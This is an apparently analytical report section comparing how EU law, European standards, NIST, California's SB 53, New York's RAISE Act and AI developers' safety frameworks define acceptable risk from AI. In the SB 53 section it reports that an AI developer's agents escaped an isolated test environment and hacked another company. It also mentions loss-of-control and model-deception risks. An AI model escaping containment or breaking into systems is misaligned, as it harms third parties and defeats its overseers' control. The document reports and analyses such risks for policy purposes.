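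To see how much the wording could matter, suppose a provider sells hospitals software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and expects the software's mistakes to cause €2 million of harm a year. The provider has four possible safeguards and considers them in order of cost-effectiveness, starting with the best. Amounts in the table are in millions of euros per year.

| Safeguard | Cost | Harm prevented | Harm remaining |
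|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about uncertain cases | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| More training data | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A nurse's check of every low-priority case | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A second system from another supplier | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the provider gives costs and benefits equal weight, it stops after the second safeguard, leaving €0.5 million of harm. If it may refuse only measures that cost more than ten times the harm they prevent, it also adds the nurse's check, which costs about three times the harm it prevents, but not the second system, which costs 50 times the harm it prevents. That leaves €0.2 million of harm. If it must reduce risk as far as possible whatever the cost, it adopts all four safeguards and then has to look for a fifth.

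None of these rules shows that the remaining harm is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino similarly argue that a provider may manage a risk as well as anyone can and still have a product whose benefits do not justify the risk. They also take seriously the objection that "reasonable" leaves a lot to the judgement of commercial firms, which would gain by resolving every doubt in favour of lower costs. They want the law to give more weight to safety than to cost, and regulators and the people affected to help decide what is acceptable.

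The final law took only part of the Parliament's wording.

| Subject | Commission's proposal (2021) | Parliament's amendments (2023) | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | Judged acceptable | Reasonably judged acceptable | Judged acceptable |
| Reducing risk through design | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
| Experts and outside stakeholders | No requirement to involve them | Involved when relevant | No requirement to involve them |
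| Benefits of the system | Not mentioned | Weighed against the measures | Not mentioned |

The governments of the member states, acting through the Council of the European Union, introduced paragraph 3, which limits the risks covered to those a provider can reasonably reduce.

The final law may be harder to apply than either proposal. On its own, "as far as technically feasible" sounds nearly as demanding as the phrase it replaced. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that it would be workable only if courts read it together with the Parliament's other references to reasonableness, and the final law dropped the most important of these. It also dropped the requirement to consult outsiders, which might have made a provider's judgement more legitimate.

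Lawyers still disagree about whether a provider may take costs and benefits into account. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024), a study supported by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, criticises the Act for considering only risks. Ebers gives the example of a medical AI system that is more accurate than its alternatives but whose reasoning nobody can follow. The rules on medical devices allow the manufacturer to argue that better diagnoses outweigh the lack of transparency. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act also allows this argument, and thinks authorities should apply the Act as if it does.

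That would make the law more workable, and it fits the Act's stated aim of supporting innovation. But it would not set a limit, because two providers could weigh the same benefit and risk differently and both call the result acceptable.

Ebers also doubts that the idea of acceptable risk suits fundamental rights. He argues that an act of discrimination is either lawful or unlawful and cannot be ranked on a scale from trivial to serious. A provider can still estimate how often its hiring software will discriminate, but it's hard to see what rate the provider could call acceptable if each instance is illegal.

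Courts could avoid deciding what level of risk is acceptable. In company law, judges in many countries ask only whether directors acted in good faith and with enough information, not whether their decision turned out well. Some lawyers want the same approach for Article 9, because a judge who knows about an accident will tend to think the provider should have foreseen it. That concern is fair, but the people harmed by a business decision are usually shareholders, who chose to invest, while a rejected applicant or a misdiagnosed patient did not choose the software. Under this approach, the hypothetical developers Alder and Birch, which applied different limits to the same estimate, would both comply, provided each had kept good records.

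### What the European standards add

EU product laws often state general requirements and leave the details to standards bodies. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write a standard. Once it appears in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. As Schuett explains, companies may comply in other ways, but without this presumption.

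The draft standard for Article 9, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Like ISO 14971, it requires a management policy for choosing the criteria. It has separate procedures for setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and an annex on the evidence supporting these criteria.

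The draft improves on ISO 31000 in one respect. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and is explicitly not meant for managing risks to the organisation itself.

According to the text in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *AI Risk Management*, the draft defines acceptable risk by society's current values, as Guide 51 does for tolerable risk. It also defines consultation, and describes how charities or other organisations can represent people whom a system may affect. For fundamental rights, it distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to interfere with under certain conditions. This distinction partly answers Ebers, since a provider can check whether those conditions hold instead of looking for a tolerable rate of violations.

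A general standard can reasonably leave out a figure, because a single number could hardly suit both exam marking and the control of a power grid. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also doubted that standards committees, made up mostly of people from the technology industry, had the legitimacy to set acceptable risks to fundamental rights. By that argument, the committee was right not to set a level. But the legislators left the details to the standard, which leaves the level to the provider, so no public body has set one.

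The standard is also late. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking their start to the availability of standards and other support, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. A law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

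National standards bodies are still collecting comments on the draft. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German version, is open for comment until 11 November 2026. iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date, which would give companies about eight months before the first duties apply.

People who want the standard to include a level of acceptable risk may find it hard to change the first edition. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional measure that allows them to skip the final vote on an AI standard if national members support it at the comment stage. The committee then deals with the comments in the next edition.

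Once published, the standard will create a presumption of compliance only if the Commission also accepts it as harmonised. A companion standard on quality management is further ahead. Members finished voting on it on 11 June 2026, but CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as not yet harmonised.

### Why 10<sup>25</sup> operations is a scope threshold

For general-purpose models, the Act does contain a number, the 10<sup>25</sup> training operations above which it presumes systemic risk.

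By a common approximation, training a model takes six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token, or piece of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

which is just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the extra duties apply. The second model is unlikely to be much more dangerous than the first. The number determines which companies have to assess systemic risk, not how much of it they may accept, so a model at a hundred times the threshold may still be lawful.

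Ebers criticises the figure even for that purpose, partly because computation is a poor guide to danger. He adds that France and Germany lobbied to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below the threshold. These objections matter less because a provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as one that does.

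### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate EU-level systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attackers. Unlike Article 9, Article 55 does not require the residual risk to be acceptable. Ebers objected in 2024 that providers had no guidance on which risks were systemic or how to mitigate them.

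The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of that guidance. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't follow the code have to show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply.

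Under the Safety and Security chapter, every signatory must assess four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

For each of the four risks, the provider defines risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, although the provider may add other measures, such as an estimate of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For cyber attacks, Alder might place a model in tier 1 if it can find known flaws in software, in tier 2 if it can break into a small firm's network without help, and in tier 3 if it can do the same to a well-defended bank. If its model has reached tier 2 but not tier 3, tier 3 meets this requirement. For systemic risks outside the four, the provider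 may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

Alder must then describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It might accept a tier 2 model if it vets its customers and monitors what they do, and a tier 3 model only if it also limits access to a few security firms. It has to justify why this approach keeps the risk acceptable.

The code also requires the provider to leave an appropriate safety margin for uncertainty, but does not say how large it should be. The provider's tests may miss some of the model's abilities, users may find ways to improve the model after release, and attackers may get around the safeguards. If Alder's tier 3 starts when a model completes half of a set of difficult attacks, Alder might apply the tier 3 safeguards at 40 per cent.

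If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has fixed the problem. It may need to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw a model already on the market, after which it reassesses the risk. This is stricter than ISO 31000, which never requires a firm to stop. Birch decided voluntarily not to release, but the code would require it to make that decision.

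Alder could still release its model, but its limit of a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a severe incident would now need a written justification and a safety margin. Alder would have to send the justification to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, and state when it would no longer hold. An official could then challenge weak reasoning. But although Alder must show that its criteria keep risk acceptable, the code doesn't define "acceptable", so Alder could argue for 1 in 100 as carefully as Birch could for 1 in 10,000.

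### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now ask a provider for its documents and any other information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

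The Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also require the provider to reduce that risk. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers make the provider's own criteria more meaningful than they would be under a purely voluntary standard. The powers are narrower than an aircraft regulator's, because the provider does not need the Commission's approval before release. Outsiders may also learn little about how the Commission uses them, since it must protect providers' confidential information. If the Commission privately persuaded one provider to lower its limit, other providers might never find out.

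The Commission could more easily act against a provider that had skipped an evaluation or ignored its own tiers than tell Alder that 1 in 100 was too high. Alder could challenge that decision in the EU's courts, and the judges would have no figure in the Act or the code to compare with Alder's. A ruling against Alder might still become a benchmark for other developers, as the British ministers' decision about Canvey Island became the basis for HSE's limit on major accidents.

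## American rules that hold developers to their own frameworks

The European Commission can at least challenge a developer's reasons for accepting a risk. In the United States, federal guidance leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish their own rules and follow them.

### Risk tolerance in the NIST framework

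The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. The opening part, *Framing Risk*, states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which NIST defines as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives.

Like ISO 31000's definition of risk, NIST's definition of risk tolerance starts from the organisation's own objectives, although outsiders would bear most of the severe risks from a frontier model. NIST acknowledges that residual risk directly affects users and communities, and that communities' norms may influence an organisation's tolerance. But it tells the organisation to define a "reasonable" tolerance for itself where no law or professional guideline sets one.

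NIST is stricter than ISO 31000 in one respect. It says that if a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because "catastrophic risks are present", developers should stop developing and deploying it until they can manage the risk sufficiently. NIST probably means that the chance of catastrophe is too high, since read literally, the passage would make even a tiny chance a reason to stop. To decide what is too high, a developer needs a risk tolerance, which NIST did not supply. NIST also concedes that as long as people struggle to specify tolerances for AI, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts. Catastrophic risk from frontier models is probably one of those contexts.

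### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and asked a group of experts for advice. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, followed in September 2025. An analysis for the California Legislature describes it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

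The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses two thresholds to determine which developers it covers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model just above the EU threshold would fall outside the Californian law.

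Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A start-up with an equally capable model would mainly have to publish basic information about the model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The law's penalty clause covers only large developers, so the state could not use it to fine the start-up for breaching these duties.

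The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than one billion dollars of damage to property. The model must also do one of three things in the incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
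- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack in which criminals closely supervise the model therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

The figures of 50 people and one billion dollars define how severe an incident has to be, but the law sets no limit on how likely it may be. The same definition of severity applies whether a developer faces a 1 in 10 chance of such an incident each year or a 1 in a million chance.

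The word "material" may exclude very small chances, but the law sets no numerical cutoff. The word also determines only which dangers the law covers. If the hypothetical developer Alder persuaded a court that its 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a severe incident was not material, it would have fewer duties. If it failed, it would have to explain how it managed the risk, but it could still take that risk.

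### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects. One is "defining and assessing thresholds" for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the developer chooses these thresholds itself. It must also describe how it applies safeguards based on its assessments, how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside assessors.

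SB 53 also requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. A developer looking for a limit on risk in SB 53 is therefore likely to turn to documents such as NIST's framework, where the guidance is to follow any limit in the law. Neither SB 53 nor NIST's framework contains a limit, so the developer has to choose one.

With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It may remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full version for five years. It must review its framework at least once a year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

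Other information goes only to the government. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports, but from 2027 the office must produce an anonymized yearly summary.

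The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a forbidden false statement or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". In the earlier example of when to stop testing, each week of delay cost the firm $0.8 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation would equal the cost of about nine days' delay. The attorney general might find several violations in one episode, but a developer with a valuable product could still decide that breaking its framework was worth the penalties.

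Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which affect whom the law covers. The department has no similar duty to advise on how much risk is acceptable.

### A strict limit broken and a lax limit kept

Suppose that two large frontier developers, Alder and Birch, each publish a limit on the yearly chance of a severe incident. SB 53 allows a limit in this form but doesn't require it. Alder's limit is 1 in 100 and Birch's is 1 in 10,000. Each estimates the chance for its new model at 1 in 1,000. Birch ignores its limit and releases its model because a rival is about to launch. Alder also releases its model, which its framework allows.

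Birch has violated SB 53 and Alder has not, although their models expose the public to the same risk. If Birch had set the same limit as Alder, it would have complied too.

The ban on false statements probably does not change this answer. It prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk. Alder accurately published its limit and its estimate, and setting a high limit does not make those statements false. If Alder advertised its model as free of serious risk, the attorney general might have a case, unless Alder made the claim in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Birch would commit a further violation if it announced that the release complied with its framework.

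The attorney general could also argue that Alder's framework does not meet the law's definition, which is a set of documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. A document with a lax limit and no safeguards might not qualify. The argument would be harder to make against Alder, which set a lax limit but has the same safeguards as Birch and followed the same careful process.

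SB 53 also protects Alder's employees who work on these risks when they report a reasonable belief that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. An employee could therefore report Alder to the attorney general even if the company had followed its framework. SB 53 has no penalty for the danger itself, so the attorney general would need to rely on one of the other laws that SB 53 leaves in force.

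Birch could also have changed its framework before the release. It would have had to publish and explain the new limit, and journalists might have noticed that the limit had become a hundred times looser just before a launch. But SB 53 sets no waiting period and no standard for a good justification, and it leaves unclear whether the old version binds the developer until the new one is published. The law makes such a change public but does not prevent it, so it falls short of the advance commitment that Koessler and colleagues recommended.

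The law therefore gives even a cautious developer a reason to promise less than it intends to do. Birch could aim for 1 in 10,000 internally and publish a limit of 1 in 100, which would leave it plenty of room for mistakes. Concern for its reputation might discourage this, but only if companies state their limits clearly enough for customers and journalists to compare them.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

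Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law in New York, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in December 2025. Its first version barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the law firm A&O Shearman. It left the meaning of "unreasonable risk" to later regulation or lawsuits, so a court could have decided that a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance was unreasonable, whatever Alder's framework allowed. But developers would have had no figure to plan around, at least until judges had decided some cases.

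An amendment that Hochul signed in March 2026 removes that ban. She had agreed changes with the legislature when she signed the original act. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the original provisions with a text close to SB 53. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators dropped the ban altogether rather than define an unreasonable risk more precisely. Caitlin Andrews, reporting for the privacy association IAPP, links the weaker final text to pressure from the technology industry. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent.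 A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the probability of a catastrophe | None | None |
| Ban on releasing a model that is unreasonably risky | None | None |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each subject |
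| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services |
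| Agency's power to make rules | May accept equivalent federal reporting rules | May also make rules to implement the act and require more reporting |

New York also requires large developers to file a statement identifying their main owners before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to pay a share of the new office's costs. This looks a little like a licence, except that the office does not have to examine the model first.

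The office could probably use its rulemaking power to require all developers to present their thresholds in the same form. Its power to set a maximum level of risk is more doubtful, because the act lets developers choose their own thresholds. Under the amended act, Birch would again be in violation and Alder would not.

### The case for "trust but verify"

Supporters of SB 53 have a serious reason for leaving so much to developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for better evidence.

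SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Frontier companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the advice Newsom sought after his veto. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a first step and want California to strengthen it.

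The argument fits the experience of other industries fairly well. TRW's costly one-second response time is a warning against fixing a number too early, and frontier AI meets several of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for letting firms write their own plans. But Coglianese and Lazer also wanted regulators to be able to check those plans, and SB 53 gives regulators little means to do so.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The statute supports this criticism. It requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit or give officials the power to inspect models.

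California has since started to build a verification system, with two laws on AI auditors that Newsom signed in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the laws regulate who may carry out audits but do not require developers to have one. Illinois does require outside audits.

Even if an excellent auditor verified Alder's estimate of 1 in 1,000, someone would still have to decide whether to accept that risk. Singer and colleagues can reply that better evidence would help legislators make that decision later. That is reasonable if the evidence arrives before the harm and legislators act on it.

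### How detailed a framework should be

According to Singer and colleagues, the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years include the level of detail in frameworks, which companies to cover, and how to sort information about incidents.

Because the law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, a careful company lawyer would probably prefer a vague promise to a detailed one. If a framework promises "appropriate safeguards" for any model with strong hacking skills, an outsider would find it hard to prove a breach. Another developer might promise not to release a model that completes 40 per cent of a named set of attacks until an independent team has spent 200 hours trying to defeat its safeguards. An investigator could check that promise against the test records, but the developer might also break it on a minor point, or find in six months that the tests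 no longer measure anything useful.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had triggered the "high" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's framework. The group claimed that OpenAI had not applied the safeguards the framework required at that level, which were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

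OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI may be right about what it meant, but it wrote the ambiguous rule and explained how to read it only when it released a model to which the rule might apply. If courts accept developers' own readings of unclear passages, publishing a vague framework will carry even less legal risk.

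State agencies could reduce this problem without choosing a level of risk. They could ask developers to name the test for each threshold, the score that triggers it, the safeguards that follow and the person who decides. New York's requirement for detail gives its new office a stronger basis for asking than California's wording does. The answers would make Alder's lax limit easier to see, but Alder could still keep that limit.

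### SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Although SB 53 was designed to gather evidence, the attack fell outside its rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites reporting by Politico. OpenAI disclosed its part voluntarily.

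Under the definition of a critical safety incident, an agent can break into another company without its developer having to report it. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only once it reaches the scale of 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count before anyone is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

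This is a serious weakness, because the law's supporters value it for the evidence it produces. Near misses would be among the most useful evidence, since they can reveal risks before a catastrophe happens. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to amend the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

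California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices. These claims are based on California's general laws about business conduct and public safety, not on a breach of OpenAI's published framework.

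Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That could cost the company far more than a $1 million penalty. He also alleges that the full extent of its violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

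No court has yet ruled on these claims. If the case goes to judgment, the judge may have to decide whether OpenAI took enough care, a question SB 53 does not cover. The ruling could give other developers some guidance, much as the 1949 coal mine case did for British employers. But it would come after an attack and depend on the facts of that attack, so it might not help them much in deciding whether to release a different model.

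Two days after the lawsuit, Newsom published recommendations for strengthening the state's AI laws. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations propose that the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards that every AI company must follow. The announcement included no figure for acceptable risk.

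## How AI developers set their own capability thresholds

California and New York penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, so the strength of those laws depends on what the developers write. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in 2023. Most of the others came after an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it had chosen them and what it would do if a model reached one. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The companies agreed to seek advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, but each made the final choice itself.

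Most companies responded by setting capability thresholds, which do not quite fit that promise. Safeguards can keep a risk below a threshold, but they usually do not change the model's underlying capabilities. A developer can use a capability threshold to determine when it needs safeguards, but it must still decide when those safeguards have made the risk tolerable.

### Three approaches to cyber attack

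The leading developers treat the risk of cyber attack quite differently from one another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. A model reaches the High level if it makes existing kinds of attack much easier to carry out on a large scale, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by developing zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

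The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one "critical capability level" for cyberattacks, defined by the additional harm a model could help attackers cause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research.

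| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ability triggers safeguards? | High: automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: developing zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carrying out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction | Giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | None for cyber attack |
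| Compared with what? | Existing tools and resources, such as those of 2021 | The harm expected without the model | None for cyber attack; for novel biological weapons, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | Internal governance bodies | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
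| What follows? | High: safeguards before release and security controls during development. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate standards | Internal approval of a safety case before release | No response tied to hacking ability |

Google DeepMind's wording is the closest of the three to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but readers have to guess how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's wording is easier to test, since an evaluator can have a model attack a well-defended system and see whether it gets in.

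The baseline matters because models improve in small steps. Suppose each new model helps attackers 10 per cent more than the one before. No model would seem alarming compared with the last, but after ten models attackers would get about 2.6 times as much help. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed date as the baseline when it chooses which abilities to track. But when its safety group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk from other companies' models, and that baseline rises as competitors release more dangerous products.

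OpenAI probably did not calculate its cyber thresholds from an amount of harm. Its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, and the definition of systemic risk there includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The financial figure is more than a hundred times lower, yet the highest cyber tier in this framework has almost the same wording as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework.

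OpenAI designates the second document as its framework under SB 53. In its passage on mitigation, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk is unacceptable. The stronger promise, to halt development at the Critical level, is in the Preparedness Framework. California might find it harder to penalize OpenAI for breaking only that promise.

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people responsible for the company's commercial success also decide whether to accept the risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. The chief executive or a delegate then accepts any residual risk. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026,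 but the company says the team remains.

### Why developers measure capability

Developers have good practical reasons for using capability thresholds. Abilities are easier to test than risks are to estimate, and developers do not have to publish how many deaths they would accept. They can also track an ability as it improves and start work on safeguards before a model reaches the threshold.

OpenAI begins with automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance. The testers imitate a determined attacker by giving the model the best available tools and using a version that almost never refuses a request. They treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. If the model reaches a pass mark, the Safety Advisory Group can decide that it has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, perhaps by outside experts. The group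 considers all the evidence, not only the test scores.

The company then writes a report on its safeguards. For each way the model could cause severe harm, the report lists a safeguard, a method of measuring its effectiveness and the level of effectiveness required. OpenAI may release a High model if these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

The framework sets no numerical limit on residual risk, so two developers could both follow it and still make opposite decisions about the same risk.

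OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened its requirements for sufficiently minimising risk in practice. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, thought the new structure more sensible than the old one. But in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism seems right about release decisions, because the framework sets out what evidence OpenAI's staff should collect but not how strong that evidence has to be.

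A company can also change what a threshold means by how it explains it. The High level covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes High as meaning models that could develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems" or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model that automated simple attacks on moderately defended firms might meet the first description but not the second. OpenAI was then planning as though every new model could reach High, so the difference may have had no effect, but a less cautious company could use such an explanation to postpone its safeguards.

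### What comparisons of the frameworks found

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in 2025 and listed nine common elements:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- tests that draw out a model's full abilities
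- the timing and frequency of tests
- accountability
- arrangements for updating the policy

The list shows which elements developers now regard as normal, but not how demanding each one is. A company can describe its conditions for halting development so loosely that it would never have to halt.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much twelve frameworks promised. They scored each one on 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 judgements. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

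They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, the score a company would get if it copied the best-scoring company's practices on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk it will accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated limit still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and that outsiders then struggle to examine the limit or notice if the company later relaxes it.

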